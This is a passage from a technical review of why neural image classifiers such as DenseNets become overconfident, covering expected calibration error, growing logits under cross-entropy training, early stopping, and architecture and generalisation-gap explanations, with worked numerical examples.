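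The effect is modest on a test set the size of CIFAR-10's. If a perfectly calibrated classifier were about 99 per cent confident on 9,000 images, and its other 1,000 predictions were spread evenly over the next ten bins down, out of 15, its accuracy would be about 95 per cent, like a DenseNet's. Its ECE would average between 0.4 and 0.5 per cent instead of zero, which is small compared with DenseNet-40's 3.28 per cent but large compared with the ECE of a network after a good correction.

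Kängsepp and colleagues measured how far reliability diagrams are from the truth. They trained DenseNet-40 and two residual networks on CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million synthetic images on which networks perform much as they do on CIFAR-10. They held out 1 million images to estimate the true relation between confidence and accuracy very precisely. They then corrected the networks' probabilities and drew reliability diagrams from smaller samples, using 15 bins of equal size. On average, the diagrams differed from the true accuracy by 1.33 points with 1,000 images, 0.85 with 3,000 and 0.66 with 10,000.

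Fitting a continuous curve of straight segments worked better, reducing the average distance from the truth for DenseNet-40 from 1.00 to 0.60 points, averaged over the three sample sizes. Kängsepp and colleagues also compared ten ways of estimating the overall calibration error of predicted-class confidence, and even the best was off by 0.44 points on average. An ECE of 3 or 4 per cent on 10,000 images is therefore solid evidence of miscalibration, but a difference of a few tenths of a point between two networks is too small to show reliably that one is better calibrated.

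#### Nearly empty bins

Maximum calibration error is even less reliable with small samples, because it takes the largest gap in any bin, however few images that bin holds. A DenseNet places most CIFAR-10 images in the top bin, so the other bins hold few. If a bin holds 20 images and the network's true accuracy on such images is 60 per cent, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 11 points. With a dozen such bins, one will probably show a large gap by chance.

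DenseNet-40's maximum calibration error of 22.44 per cent comes from a bin that holds at most 14.6 per cent of the test images, and possibly far fewer. A larger bin with that gap would by itself push the ECE above 3.28 per cent. The limit is tighter for the house-number network, which has a maximum calibration error of 19.36 per cent and an ECE of 0.44 per cent. Its worst bin can hold at most 600 of the 26,032 test images.

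Guo and colleagues themselves warn that this measure seems very sensitive to the choice of bins and is less suited to small test sets. In their 2025 paper on *h-calibration*, Wenjian Huang and colleagues omit it from their evaluation for similar reasons, although they use 17 other calibration measures.

#### One class out of ten

ECE depends only on the probability of the predicted class. A network that gives 80 per cent to "cat" could spread the other 20 per cent over the remaining classes in any way without changing its ECE. ECE also pools all predicted classes. Suppose a network makes equal numbers of "cat" and "ship" predictions at 80 per cent confidence, and 70 per cent of the "cat" predictions and 90 per cent of the "ship" predictions are correct. The average accuracy is 80 per cent, so this bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though the network is overconfident when it predicts "cat"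 and underconfident when it predicts "ship".

Class-wise ECE addresses both problems. For each class, it bins the probabilities that the network gives that class on all test images and compares them with how often the class is correct. It then averages the results over all classes. Vasilev and D'yakonov found a class-wise ECE of 0.95 per cent on CIFAR-10 for the DenseNet-121 from Mukhoti and colleagues, and 0.51 per cent for their better calibrated one. The two networks rank in the same order by ordinary ECE.

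Averaging over classes makes it hard to compare datasets, though. On CIFAR-100, the DenseNet-121 from Mukhoti and colleagues has a class-wise ECE of only 0.46 per cent, although its ordinary ECE is more than four times as high as on CIFAR-10. Most images get a probability near zero for most of the 100 classes, so the gaps between predicted probability and actual frequency are small there and pull the average down. The sum of the class-wise errors is 9.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 46 per cent on CIFAR-100.

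The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Wenjian Huang and colleagues measured a class-wise error that leaves out probabilities below a threshold, using network outputs from a public benchmark. On CIFAR-10, the uncorrected DenseNet-40 had an error of 0.061, while a ResNet-110 and a Wide ResNet-32 both had about 0.052. DenseNet-40 was the worst of the three by this measure, although it had the lowest ECE in the tests by Guo and colleagues. The benchmark may contain different trained copies of the networks, which could account for some of the change. But the same paper also compared the full list of ten probabilities with the true frequencies, and by that measure the same three networks were within 4 per cent of each other, with DenseNet-40 slightly ahead.

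#### Calibration without information

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help to tell right predictions from wrong ones. A program that copied every class prediction of DenseNet-40 but always reported a confidence of 94.09 per cent, the network's accuracy on the test set, would have an ECE of zero on that set. Its confidence would be the same for the 591 wrong predictions as for the right ones.

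This loss of information raises the NLL. If the program spread the remaining 5.91 per cent evenly over the other nine classes, its NLL would be 0.354, much worse than the overconfident DenseNet's 0.2228. But NLL mixes calibration with how well a network separates the classes, so Wenjian Huang and colleagues report it only as a reference. On CIFAR-10, for example, LeNet-5 has a slightly lower ECE than DenseNet-40, but its NLL is 0.4688, more than twice as high.

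## How does standard training produce the overconfidence?

By the end of standard training, a DenseNet classifies almost all of its training images correctly. Gradient descent can still lower the loss by enlarging the logits, which makes the network more confident. The larger logits also raise its confidence on test images, including the ones it gets wrong.

### How the loss falls without better predictions

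For an image of class y, the cross-entropy loss equals

loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(z_j − z_y))

where the sum runs over all the other classes j. Only the differences between logits matter. If the network classifies the image correctly, z_y is the largest logit, so every difference z_j − z_y is negative. Doubling all the logits makes the differences twice as negative, so every term in the sum shrinks and the loss falls. If the prediction is wrong, at least one difference is positive. Its term grows exponentially with the scale of the logits and soon dominates the loss.

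A DenseNet's logits are weighted sums of its pooled features, so gradient descent can enlarge them by increasing either the classifier's weights or the features. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up the logits lowers the loss on every image without changing any predictions. The network uses the same weights on test images, so their logits grow too.

Suppose a network with ten classes always gives its predicted class a logit of 5 and the other nine a logit of 0. It gets all the training images right and, like DenseNet-40, 94.09 per cent of the test images. The table shows the effect of doubling its logits.

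| | Logit of 5 | Logit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence (%) | 94.28 | 99.96 |
| Loss on a correct image | 0.059 | 0.0004 |
| Loss on a wrong image | 5.1 | 10.0 |
| Average loss on training images | 0.059 | 0.0004 |
| Average loss on test images | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Test accuracy (%) | 94.09 | 94.09 |
| ECE on test images (%) | 0.19 | 5.87 |

The training loss falls to less than a hundredth of its earlier value, while the test loss rises by two thirds. Correctly classified test images lower the average test loss by 0.06, but the few misclassified ones raise it by 0.29.

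In this example, the average loss on any set of images is lowest when confidence equals accuracy on that set. For the test images, the loss is lowest at a logit of 4.97. For the training images, it is lowest at 6.8 if the network gets 99 per cent of them right and at 9.1 if it gets 99.9 per cent right. At 100 per cent the loss has no minimum, because a larger logit always lowers it. Training therefore pushes confidence towards the accuracy on the training images, which is higher than the accuracy on new ones.

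The push toward larger logits weakens as the logits grow. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit is −0.057 at a logit of 5 and −0.0004 at 10, about 140 times smaller. Weight decay also counteracts the growth by shrinking the weights at every step. When Guo and colleagues varied the weight decay of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, calibration kept improving as weight decay increased well past the value that gave the best accuracy. Choosing weight decay for accuracy alone may therefore leave it too low for good calibration.

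### Measurements during training

A real network gives different images different logits, and its features keep changing as it trains. Two groups of researchers measured the test loss throughout training to see whether it rises as the example predicts.

Guo and colleagues tracked the test error and test loss of a 110-layer ResNet with stochastic depth as it trained on CIFAR-100. When they cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 250, both dropped immediately. The loss then began to rise again, while the error fell from 29 to 27 per cent, or about 200 fewer mistakes on 10,000 images. The network was overfitting, which made its probabilities worse even as its predicted classes became more accurate.

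Mukhoti and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and tracked the loss separately for images it classified correctly and images it misclassified. After epoch 150, when they cut the learning rate tenfold, the average test loss and the ECE both rose markedly. The loss on correctly classified test images kept falling, so the whole increase in test loss came from the misclassified ones.

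They also tracked the entropy of the predicted probabilities, −Σ p_i ln p_i, which measures how evenly a network spreads probability over the classes. With ten classes, entropy is 2.30 when all are equally likely and zero when one class has all the probability. In the example above, doubling the logits lowers it from 0.34 to 0.004. In the ResNet-50, entropy fell throughout training for both correctly classified and misclassified test images. The loss on the misclassified images was rising, which means that probability was moving away from the right class and the network was becoming more confident in its wrong answers.

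The group of misclassified images changes during training, which complicates the comparison. As the network corrects its easier mistakes, the harder ones remain, and this alone would raise the group's average loss. But it can't explain the rise in average loss over all test images, since that average doesn't depend on how the images are grouped.

By the end of training, most of the errors had confidence close to 100 per cent. Mukhoti and colleagues report that a ResNet-110 gave 97.1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images a confidence above 99 per cent, and that 3.7 per cent of these predictions were wrong. Those are about 356 errors, nearly three quarters of the network's total. The same calculation for the ResNet-50 gives about 315 errors, or 64 per cent of its total. The ResNet-50 labelled one automobile as a truck with 99.99 per cent confidence.

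If growing logits cause the overconfidence, the network's weights should grow too. Mukhoti and colleagues compared the ResNet-50, trained with cross-entropy, with three others trained with focal loss, which gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. The cross-entropy network's classifier weights were the smallest of the four at first, but they became the largest between epochs 150 and 250, as its calibration got worse. The inputs to its classifier were the largest of the four throughout training.

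These training curves all come from ResNets, while the evidence for DenseNet comes from networks that had finished training. The DenseNet-121 that Mukhoti and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had a test loss of 0.429, and dividing all its logits by 2.4 lowered the loss to 0.218. The division doesn't change which class the network predicts, so about half of the loss came from the size of the logits, as the mechanism would lead us to expect. These results don't show when during training the logits became too large.

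### Why finite data changes the best answer

Cross-entropy loss, averaged over every image a network might receive, is lowest when the network predicts the true probabilities. Training lowers the average over a limited set of images, and different predictions minimise that average.

Suppose 100 training images look much alike, and 80 of them show cats and 20 show dogs. If a network can't tell them apart, it has to give them all the same probability of "cat". A probability of 0.8 gives the lowest average loss, 0.50. But a large network can find accidental details, such as a few background pixels, that separate these particular dogs from these particular cats. It can then give every correct label a probability close to one, which brings the training loss close to zero.

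The accidental details don't help with new images. If the network is 99.9 per cent confident in its answer for each new image of this kind and gets 80 per cent of them right, its average loss is 1.38, nearly three times what it would be at 80 per cent confidence. Each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 has a single label, so the training loss is lowest when the network is 100 per cent confident in every label. DenseNet-40 has about 20 parameters per training image, which is more than enough to get close to that.

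Repeating the same examples during training makes the overconfidence possible. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) cite findings that large models trained in a single pass over their data are approximately calibrated. Such a model can't lower the loss on an example by memorising it, because the example doesn't appear again. The original DenseNet recipe uses each CIFAR-10 image 300 times, varied only by mirroring and shifting.

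Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that the same thing happens in logistic regression, a much simpler classifier with two classes, fixed input features and a single layer of weights. The proof assumes noisy labels, so even a classifier that knew the true probabilities would make some errors.

With at least as many independent features as training examples, however, some boundary almost certainly separates the training examples perfectly, for much the same reason that 1,000 equations in 2,000 unknowns usually have a solution. Gradient descent then settles on a direction for the weights, but their length grows without limit. Since the direction alone determines the predictions, the growing length only increases the model's confidence. In the limit, the expected loss on new data is infinite and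 the calibration error doesn't go away.

A DenseNet learns its features as well as its final weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But the theorem does show that a classifier can become overconfident without depth or convolutions. Training it with cross-entropy loss for enough steps on data it can fit perfectly is sufficient.

### Margins and curvature

Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, study how calibration changes during training through the margin, the correct class's logit minus the largest of the other logits. The margin is positive for a correct prediction and negative for a wrong one. They define Q as the average of e^(−margin) over a set of images and prove that, with K classes,

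ECE ≤ (K − 1) Q

The proof compares each image's confidence with 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. ECE can't exceed the average of these gaps, because grouping images into bins only lets gaps in opposite directions cancel. Each gap is at most one minus the probability of the correct class. By the softmax formula, that quantity is at most (K − 1) e^(−margin). Averaging over the images gives the bound. (In the paper, Q uses the smallest margin that any slight change to the image can produce. This makes Q larger, so the bound still holds.)

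Once a network gets all its training images right, ECE on those images also has a lower limit:

Q/K ≤ ECE ≤ (K − 1) Q

Here Q uses the ordinary margin. In the ten-class example with a logit of 5, every training image has a margin of 5, so Q is 0.0067 and the ECE must lie between 0.07 and 6.1 per cent. It is 5.7 per cent, because accuracy is 100 per cent and confidence is 94.3 per cent. As the margins grow, both limits fall towards zero, so enlarging the logits improves calibration on the training images.

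The bound is of little use for test images. Every misclassified image has a margin of zero or less, so it contributes at least 1 to the average, Q. DenseNet-40 has an error of 5.91 per cent on CIFAR-10, so Q is at least 0.0591 and the bound is at least 53 per cent. In the example the bound is far above 100 per cent, which no ECE can exceed. The formula still shows how strongly a few confident mistakes affect Q. Doubling the logits raises Q on the test images from about 9 to about 1,300.

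The same quantity also limits curvature, or sharpness, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. This second bound assumes a limit on how strongly the logits respond to changes in the weights. Morosini and colleagues had observed a correlation between ECE and curvature during training, and they suggest that it arises because the same quantity limits both. The correlation surprised them because it was strong well before the network had fitted all its training images. Measuring curvature takes a lot of computation, so they used a small network with two hidden layers of 200 units and no convolutions, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images.

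They compared five optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes. Besides stochastic gradient descent, they tested full gradient descent, which uses all the training images at every step. AdamW adjusts the step size for each weight, and Muon evens out the size of the changes across directions. SAM steers the weights towards values around which the loss stays low. The table gives the average correlation between ECE and curvature during training, where 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly.

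| Optimiser | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |
| SAM | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On the training images, ECE and curvature both rose early in training and later fell for every optimiser. On the test images, the link between them held for three optimisers but disappeared for AdamW and Muon. The figure for Muon varied by 0.28 between learning rates, so it isn't clearly negative. Muon produced unusually large training margins and almost perfect calibration on the training images, but its test ECE stayed high. This fits the growing-logits explanation better than one based on curvature alone.

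Other results count against curvature as the main cause. SAM kept curvature lower than ordinary gradient descent did, but its training ECE peaked at about the same level. Muon had a lower peak even though it didn't reach especially flat regions of the loss. High correlations over time are weak evidence of causation, since many quantities change together as a network learns.

Morosini and colleagues also trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with four of the optimisers. With cross-entropy loss, its ECE was at most 0.6 per cent on the training images but between 2.0 and 8.1 per cent on the test images. It classified at least 99.5 per cent of the training images correctly, but its test accuracy was 75 to 85 per cent, well below a DenseNet's. Results on the validation images peaked well before the last of the 10,000 steps and then got worse. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments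 cover only small image classifiers, and they don't claim that the bounds are tight.

Their most direct test of cross-entropy's role compares it with squared error. They trained the small network to give the correct class a logit of 1 and every other class a logit of 0. Because these targets are finite, squared error doesn't push the logits to keep growing. A network that hits the targets exactly has a softmax confidence of e/(e + 9), or 23 per cent, even when all its predictions are right. The trained networks were severely underconfident. Squared error used this way doesn't fix the calibration, but the result shows that a network can fit the training images without becoming nearly certain.

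### Stopping early

If the test loss starts to rise partway through training, one option is to stop there. Mukhoti and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. They used validation images to choose the epoch with the lowest ECE, the lowest loss or the lowest error, then measured each version on the test images.

| Stopping point | Epoch | Test error (%) | Test ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
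| Lowest validation ECE | 151 | 7.34 | 1.69 |
| Lowest validation loss | 153 | 6.69 | 2.28 |
| Lowest validation error | 344 | 5.00 | 4.46 |
| No early stopping | 350 | 4.95 | 4.35 |

Stopping at epoch 151 lowers the ECE by more than half, but the network misclassifies 239 more images out of 10,000. The last 200 epochs make the network more accurate but make its confidence a worse estimate of its accuracy, so no single stopping point is best for both.

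Berta and colleagues explain this trade-off by splitting the loss into two parts. Refinement error is the loss that would remain after the best possible relabelling of the network's probabilities, for example by replacing every 99.96 per cent with 94.09. It measures how well the network separates the classes. Calibration error is the rest of the loss, the part that relabelling would remove. (It is in the units of the loss, so it isn't the same number as the ECE.)

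In the ten-class example, the refinement error is 0.35 with either set of logits. The calibration error rises from close to zero with a logit of 5 to about 0.24 with a logit of 10, and this rise accounts for the whole increase in test loss. In a real network, refinement error can fall while calibration error rises. That would explain how the ResNet's test loss in Guo and colleagues' experiment could rise while its predictions improved.

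Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration error reached its minimum before refinement error did. The total loss, which is the sum of the two, was lowest at a point in between. They trained the network without weight decay to make the effect easier to see, so the gap is probably smaller under standard training.

They recommend stopping training when refinement error is lowest and correcting the confidence afterwards. To estimate refinement error after each epoch, they divide all the logits by one number fitted on validation images (temperature scaling) and record the remaining loss. They tested this on ResNet-18s trained with weight decay, with ten runs for each dataset, and applied temperature scaling to every final network. On CIFAR-10, their rule gave an average test loss of 0.154 and an accuracy of 95.1 per cent, compared with 0.161 and 94.6 per cent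 for stopping at the lowest validation loss. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the loss from 1.015 to 0.983 and barely changed accuracy.

The gain on CIFAR-10 doesn't depend on estimating refinement error this way, since stopping at the highest validation accuracy worked about as well, with a loss of 0.155. On CIFAR-100, that criterion did worse than the refinement-based rule, with a loss of 1.001.

Early stopping has a stronger theoretical justification for logistic regression. Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time gives probabilities that approach the true ones as the amount of training data grows. One of their rules is to stop as soon as the training loss falls to the level the true parameters would give. With the 80 cats and 20 dogs, that level is 0.50, and a lower training loss would come from fitting chance patterns in the sample.

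Nobody can apply this rule directly, because it requires knowing the true parameters. Wu and colleagues present it as a guarantee for the best possible stopping time, which researchers would have to estimate from validation data. They also show that early stopping has an effect similar to that of weight decay, since both keep the weights from growing too large.

In their setting, early stopping improves accuracy as well as calibration. They prove that, for a broad class of problems, a classifier that fits every training label needs exponentially many examples to get close to the lowest possible error, while an early-stopped one needs only polynomially many. Stopping the ResNet-50 at epoch 151, however, made it less accurate. The difference may arise because a deep network keeps improving its features late in training, whereas logistic regression has fixed features and can only adjust its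 weights.

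## Is the cause the architecture, the size of the model or the limits of its generalisation?

Growing logits explain how a network becomes overconfident once it fits its training images, but not why some networks become much more overconfident than others. Researchers have blamed particular architectures, large networks with weak regularisation, the generalisation gap, and the statistics of fitting any model to a limited sample. The evidence best supports the view that the generalisation gap makes overconfidence possible, and that size and training settings affect how severe it is. Whether dense connections matter is still unknown, because the published comparisons also change other things.

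### Size and regularisation

Guo and colleagues looked for causes by changing one property of a network at a time.

| Property | Networks | Effect on calibration | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | ResNets with 64 filters per layer | Worse with more layers | Generally better |
| Width | 14-layer ResNets | Worse with more filters | Generally better |
| Batch normalisation | 6-layer convolutional network | Worse with it | Slightly better |
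| Weight decay | 110-layer ResNet | Better with more | Best at a moderate value |

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" tested depth and width on CIFAR-100, where even the smallest ResNets were somewhat miscalibrated. It attributes the worse calibration of larger networks to their ability to lower the training loss further, which late in training means becoming more confident. Networks with batch normalisation tended to be worse calibrated at both low and high learning rates, but the paper couldn't establish how normalisation affects the final probabilities. Batch normalisation may also have affected calibration indirectly, because networks that used it seemed to need less weight decay. The best ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth as much weight decay as their predecessors.

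Guo and colleagues write that they "cannot claim causality". This caution applies most to their broader claim that these trends explain why networks in 2017 were worse calibrated than those of the 1990s. LeNet-5 and a 110-layer ResNet differ in many ways besides the four in the table, and normalisation may affect a 100-layer network differently from a 6-layer one.

None of the four experiments used a DenseNet. The nearest evidence comes from MSDNet, a densely connected network with a classifier at each of eight depths. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) reports that on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 65.1 per cent at the first classifier to 74.9 at the last, while ECE rose from 6.2 to 13.9 per cent. The ratio of ECE to error rate tripled, from 0.18 to 0.55. A larger MSDNet was also more overconfident than a smaller one, especially at the later classifiers.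 However, the eight classifiers share their early layers, so the last one isn't quite the same as a deeper network trained separately.

Ordinary DenseNets show less of a trend. When Vasilev and D'yakonov measured ECE on CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 scored only 0.25 points higher than DenseNet-121, although the larger model has more than three times as many parameters. On 5,000 test images, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

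### Architecture

By 2021 the most accurate image classifiers no longer fitted the pattern that Guo and colleagues had found. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 models from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). Two families without an ordinary convolutional design were among the best calibrated: the vision transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, which combines information across image patches using simple layers of weights.

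On ImageNet, a small ViT had an error of 19.4 per cent and an ECE of 1.0 per cent, and a large one had an error of 11.8 per cent and an ECE of 1.7 per cent. For comparison, Minderer and colleagues plotted the 2017 result for DenseNet-161, an ECE of 6.28 per cent. The two studies used different bins to calculate ECE, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

They then checked whether size or pretraining could explain the differences between families. In most families, the larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. At any given accuracy, however, ViTs were better calibrated than BiT models, which are ResNets pretrained on large datasets. Making a BiT model larger or smaller didn't close that gap, so size couldn't fully explain it.

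One comparison used BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images before their final training on ImageNet. After temperature scaling, which removes general over- or underconfidence, the ECE of a 50-layer model was 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 per cent respectively. A wider 101-layer model had 2.72, 3.11 and 2.36 per cent, with no clear trend. Longer pretraining lowered the 101-layer model's error from 23.2 to 17.6 per cent but raised its ECE from 1.9 to 2.8 per cent.

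Minderer and colleagues conclude that architecture is probably a major cause, and they speculate that convolution's built-in assumptions about neighbouring pixels play a part. They argue by elimination but rule out only two alternatives, and model families also differ in their optimisers, augmentation and regularisation. One convolutional family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was strongly underconfident, which they suggest was due to label smoothing during training.

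The effect of size is also hard to measure. For BiT models after temperature scaling, ECE and error were almost linearly related, but the number of bins determined whether ECE rose or fell with error. Using more bins inflates ECE, especially for less accurate models.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) is a newer comparison of six networks on ImageNet, and its results don't support a simple split between convolutional networks and transformers. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, had an accuracy of 86.2 per cent and an ECE of 9.4 per cent, while a ViT, a transformer, had an accuracy of 81.8 per cent and an ECE of 3.8 per cent. ConvNeXt was underconfident, as were two recent transformers, BEiT and EVA, whereas the older networks of both kinds tended to be overconfident. After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt had the lower ECE, at 1.6 per cent compared with 2.1 per cent for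 the ViT.

Hekler and colleagues also adapted the networks to four medical datasets, ranging from about 800 images to more than 110,000. On all four, the convolutional networks, old and new, were better calibrated than the transformers. If convolution itself caused poor calibration, it should have done so on X-rays and skin photographs too. The results suggest that an architecture's effect on calibration depends on the data and the training.

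This leaves little evidence that dense connections in particular cause DenseNet's miscalibration. Guo and colleagues also found miscalibration in networks that have almost nothing in common with DenseNet. A three-layer text classifier that averages word vectors had an ECE of 8.02 per cent and an error of 20.06 per cent on news articles. A recurrent network had an ECE of 6.63 per cent and an error of 11.81 per cent on film reviews. Relative to their errors, these ECEs are about as large as those of DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10.

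### The generalisation gap

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, propose a cause that could apply to any architecture. They start by splitting the calibration error on test images into two parts:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

This inequality always holds. They then make two claims based on experiments with networks trained on cross-entropy loss. The first is that training ECE is close to zero, even early in training, when the network still misclassifies many training images. The second is that

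|test ECE − training ECE| ≤ |test error − training error|

Together, the claims imply that a network with nearly the same error on training and test images should be well calibrated.

A plausible reason for the first claim is that training pushes confidence towards accuracy on the training images. Nothing in training does the same for test images.

To test the claims, Carrell and colleagues used CIFAR-5m, the set of synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. Its size let them compare two ways of training. In one, a network trained on the same 10,000 images 100 times. In the other, it trained on new images at every step, a million in total, so it could not memorise them. Their main experiments used only two classes, cars and trucks.

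A ViT trained on the repeated images went through the expected stages. For roughly the first 1,000 steps, its ECE was below 5 per cent on both training and test images, although its test error was above 20 per cent for part of that time. The model then started to give most images a confidence of 90 per cent or more. By step 4,032, training error and training ECE were close to zero, while test ECE had risen almost to the test error. A ViT trained on new images at every step kept its test ECE at or below 5 per cent over a wide range of test errors.

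Carrell and colleagues compared a DenseNet with a ResNet, AlexNet, plain convolutional networks, ViTs and MLP-Mixers. The bound held for all of them throughout training. They found the same trends with ten classes and 25,000 images. They trained the DenseNet without weight decay or augmentation, which encourages overfitting, so its results don't show how large the gap would be under the original recipe.

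#### What the bound can explain

The second claim is hard to violate at the end of training. If a network has zero error and zero ECE on its training images and is overconfident in every bin on the test images, its test ECE can't exceed its test error, so the bound holds automatically. Results from earlier in training and from networks trained on new images are more informative.

The bound isn't a mathematical law either, as an invented two-class example shows. On its training images, a network is 100 per cent confident in 88 per cent of its predictions, all correct, and 50 per cent confident in the rest, half of them correct. Its error is 6 per cent and its ECE is zero. On test images, the mix of confidence levels and the error are the same, so the error gap is zero, but all the mistakes are among the fully confident predictions and the ECE is 12 per cent. Carrell and colleagues acknowledge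 that neither claim is universal, and their evidence is that real networks rarely behave like this one.

The following illustration applies the bound to the DenseNets that Guo and colleagues measured. It assumes zero training ECE and, for the CIFAR datasets, zero training error as well.

| Network and dataset | Test error (%) | Largest ECE allowed (%) | Measured ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-10 | 5.91 | 5.91 | 3.28 |
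| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-100 | 26.45 | 26.45 | 10.37 |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | 22.57 | 22.57 minus training error | 6.28 |

The CIFAR results satisfy the bound, but they were very unlikely to break it. ImageNet is a better test because networks often misclassify a substantial share of its training images. For DenseNet-161, the bound would fail if the training error were above 22.57 − 6.28 = 16.29 per cent. Anyone with the trained network could check this by running it on the training images.

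The bound limits the ECE but doesn't predict it. Mukhoti et al. and Xie et al. each trained a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100. The two networks had almost the same test error, but one had two and a half times the ECE of the other. If both networks fitted their training images, their error gaps were almost the same too.

The choice of optimiser matters too. Morosini and colleagues trained the same ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with four optimisers and the same loss.

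| Optimiser | Test error (%) | Test ECE (%) | ECE ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 24.8 | 8.1 | 0.33 |
| Muon | 19.7 | 6.5 | 0.33 |
| AdamW | 19.3 | 6.1 | 0.32 |
| SAM | 15.0 | 2.0 | 0.13 |

For the first three optimisers, ECE was about a third of the test error. SAM had the lowest error, and its ECE was a much smaller fraction of that error. The optimiser can therefore change the ratio of ECE to error even when the architecture and size stay the same. ECE varied fourfold across the optimisers, more than it did across the four modern networks that Guo and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10.

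The first claim also needs qualifying, because training ECE isn't always close to zero during training. Morosini and colleagues saw it rise early on in their small network.

Other researchers have proved bounds on the difference between training and test ECE using quantities other than the error gap. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) proves that if a two-class network's outputs have nearly the same statistics on training and test data, its calibration errors on the two must also be similar. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) uses a measure of how much a network's predictions reveal about which examples it was trained on. Both results support the idea that memorising training data harms calibration, but neither proves that the error gap is the right bound.

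### Estimation from a limited sample

*Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model can be overconfident even when it is too small to memorise its training data. The paper studies logistic regression with two classes, where the model's confidence in class 1 is σ(w·x). Here x is a list of d input features, w is a list of d weights, w·x is the weighted sum of the features, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns that sum into a probability.

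Bai and colleagues study calibration under very favourable conditions. The features are independent and normally distributed, and the true labels follow a logistic model with weights w*, so the model being trained can represent the correct probabilities. There are n training examples, many more than the d weights. In this setting, they prove that if n and d both grow while d/n stays fixed at a small enough value, minimising the cross-entropy loss without weight decay gives a model that is overconfident at every confidence level between 50 and 100 per cent. When d/n is small, the excess confidence is roughly proportional to d/n, so ten times as much data would cut it to about a tenth.

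The reason is that the fitted weights never point in exactly the right direction. Let θ be the angle between the fitted and true weights, r the length of the fitted weights divided by that of the true ones, and g the length of the true ones. Among all inputs to which the model gives a score of s, class 1 is correct with a frequency equal to the average of

σ( (cos θ / r) s + g sin θ Z )

where Z is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The first term shrinks the score. Part of any high score comes from the error in the fitted weights and has nothing to do with the label, so the true score is on average less extreme. The second term adds random variation. At positive scores, σ flattens out as it rises, so a downward change lowers the probability by more than an equal upward change raises it. Both effects make the true frequency lower than the model's confidence.

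Suppose the fitted weights are 10 per cent too long (r = 1.1), the cosine of the angle is 0.95 and g is 1. A confidence of 90 per cent corresponds to a score of 2.20. Shrinking reduces the score to 1.90, a probability of 87.0 per cent, and the random variation lowers this to 86.6, so the model is 3.4 points overconfident. Weight decay can help by shortening the fitted weights, as long as it doesn't turn them too far from the right direction.

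Bai and colleagues checked the result in simulations with 100 features and 400 to 10,000 examples. The models were overconfident at every sample size, by amounts that closely matched the theory. The team also fitted a logistic regression to the raw pixels of five CIFAR-10 classes, with 25,000 training images and 3,072 features. This model was also overconfident, although real photographs don't meet the theorem's conditions.

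But overconfidence isn't inevitable. When Bai and colleagues replaced σ with a specially designed curve, the fitted model was slightly underconfident at confidence levels between 50 and 51 per cent.

Later theory supports the result for logistic regression. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) compares unregularised logistic regression with the best possible estimate from the same data, and also finds it overconfident on average. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, show that the angle θ is enough to correct this overconfidence. They mix the model's predictions with those of a classifier that only guesses, using a weight that depends on θ, and prove that the result is calibrated when the numbers of examples and features grow together.

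The theorem doesn't predict how overconfident a DenseNet should be, because it requires more examples than parameters and DenseNet-40 has far more parameters than training images. The final classifier alone is closer to the theorem's conditions, since it has 448 input features and is trained on 50,000 images, or about 0.009 features per image. If those features had been fixed in advance, the theorem would suggest only slight overconfidence. But the network learns its features from the same 50,000 images, which lets it separate the classes in the training set almost perfectly.

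### Where the explanations agree and conflict

The results on logistic regression agree well with those of Carrell and colleagues. The fitted weights suit the training examples slightly better than new ones. Statisticians have long known that for large samples the resulting gap in loss is about d/n, the same order as the overconfidence. Bai and colleagues therefore show that a model can have a generalisation gap without excess parameters. Wu and colleagues study models with at least as many features as examples.

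Weak regularisation also fits this account, since weight decay and early stopping both limit how closely a model fits its training data. Wu and colleagues prove that in logistic regression, for matching settings, the two methods' weight vectors differ in direction by at most 45 degrees, and one is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the other.

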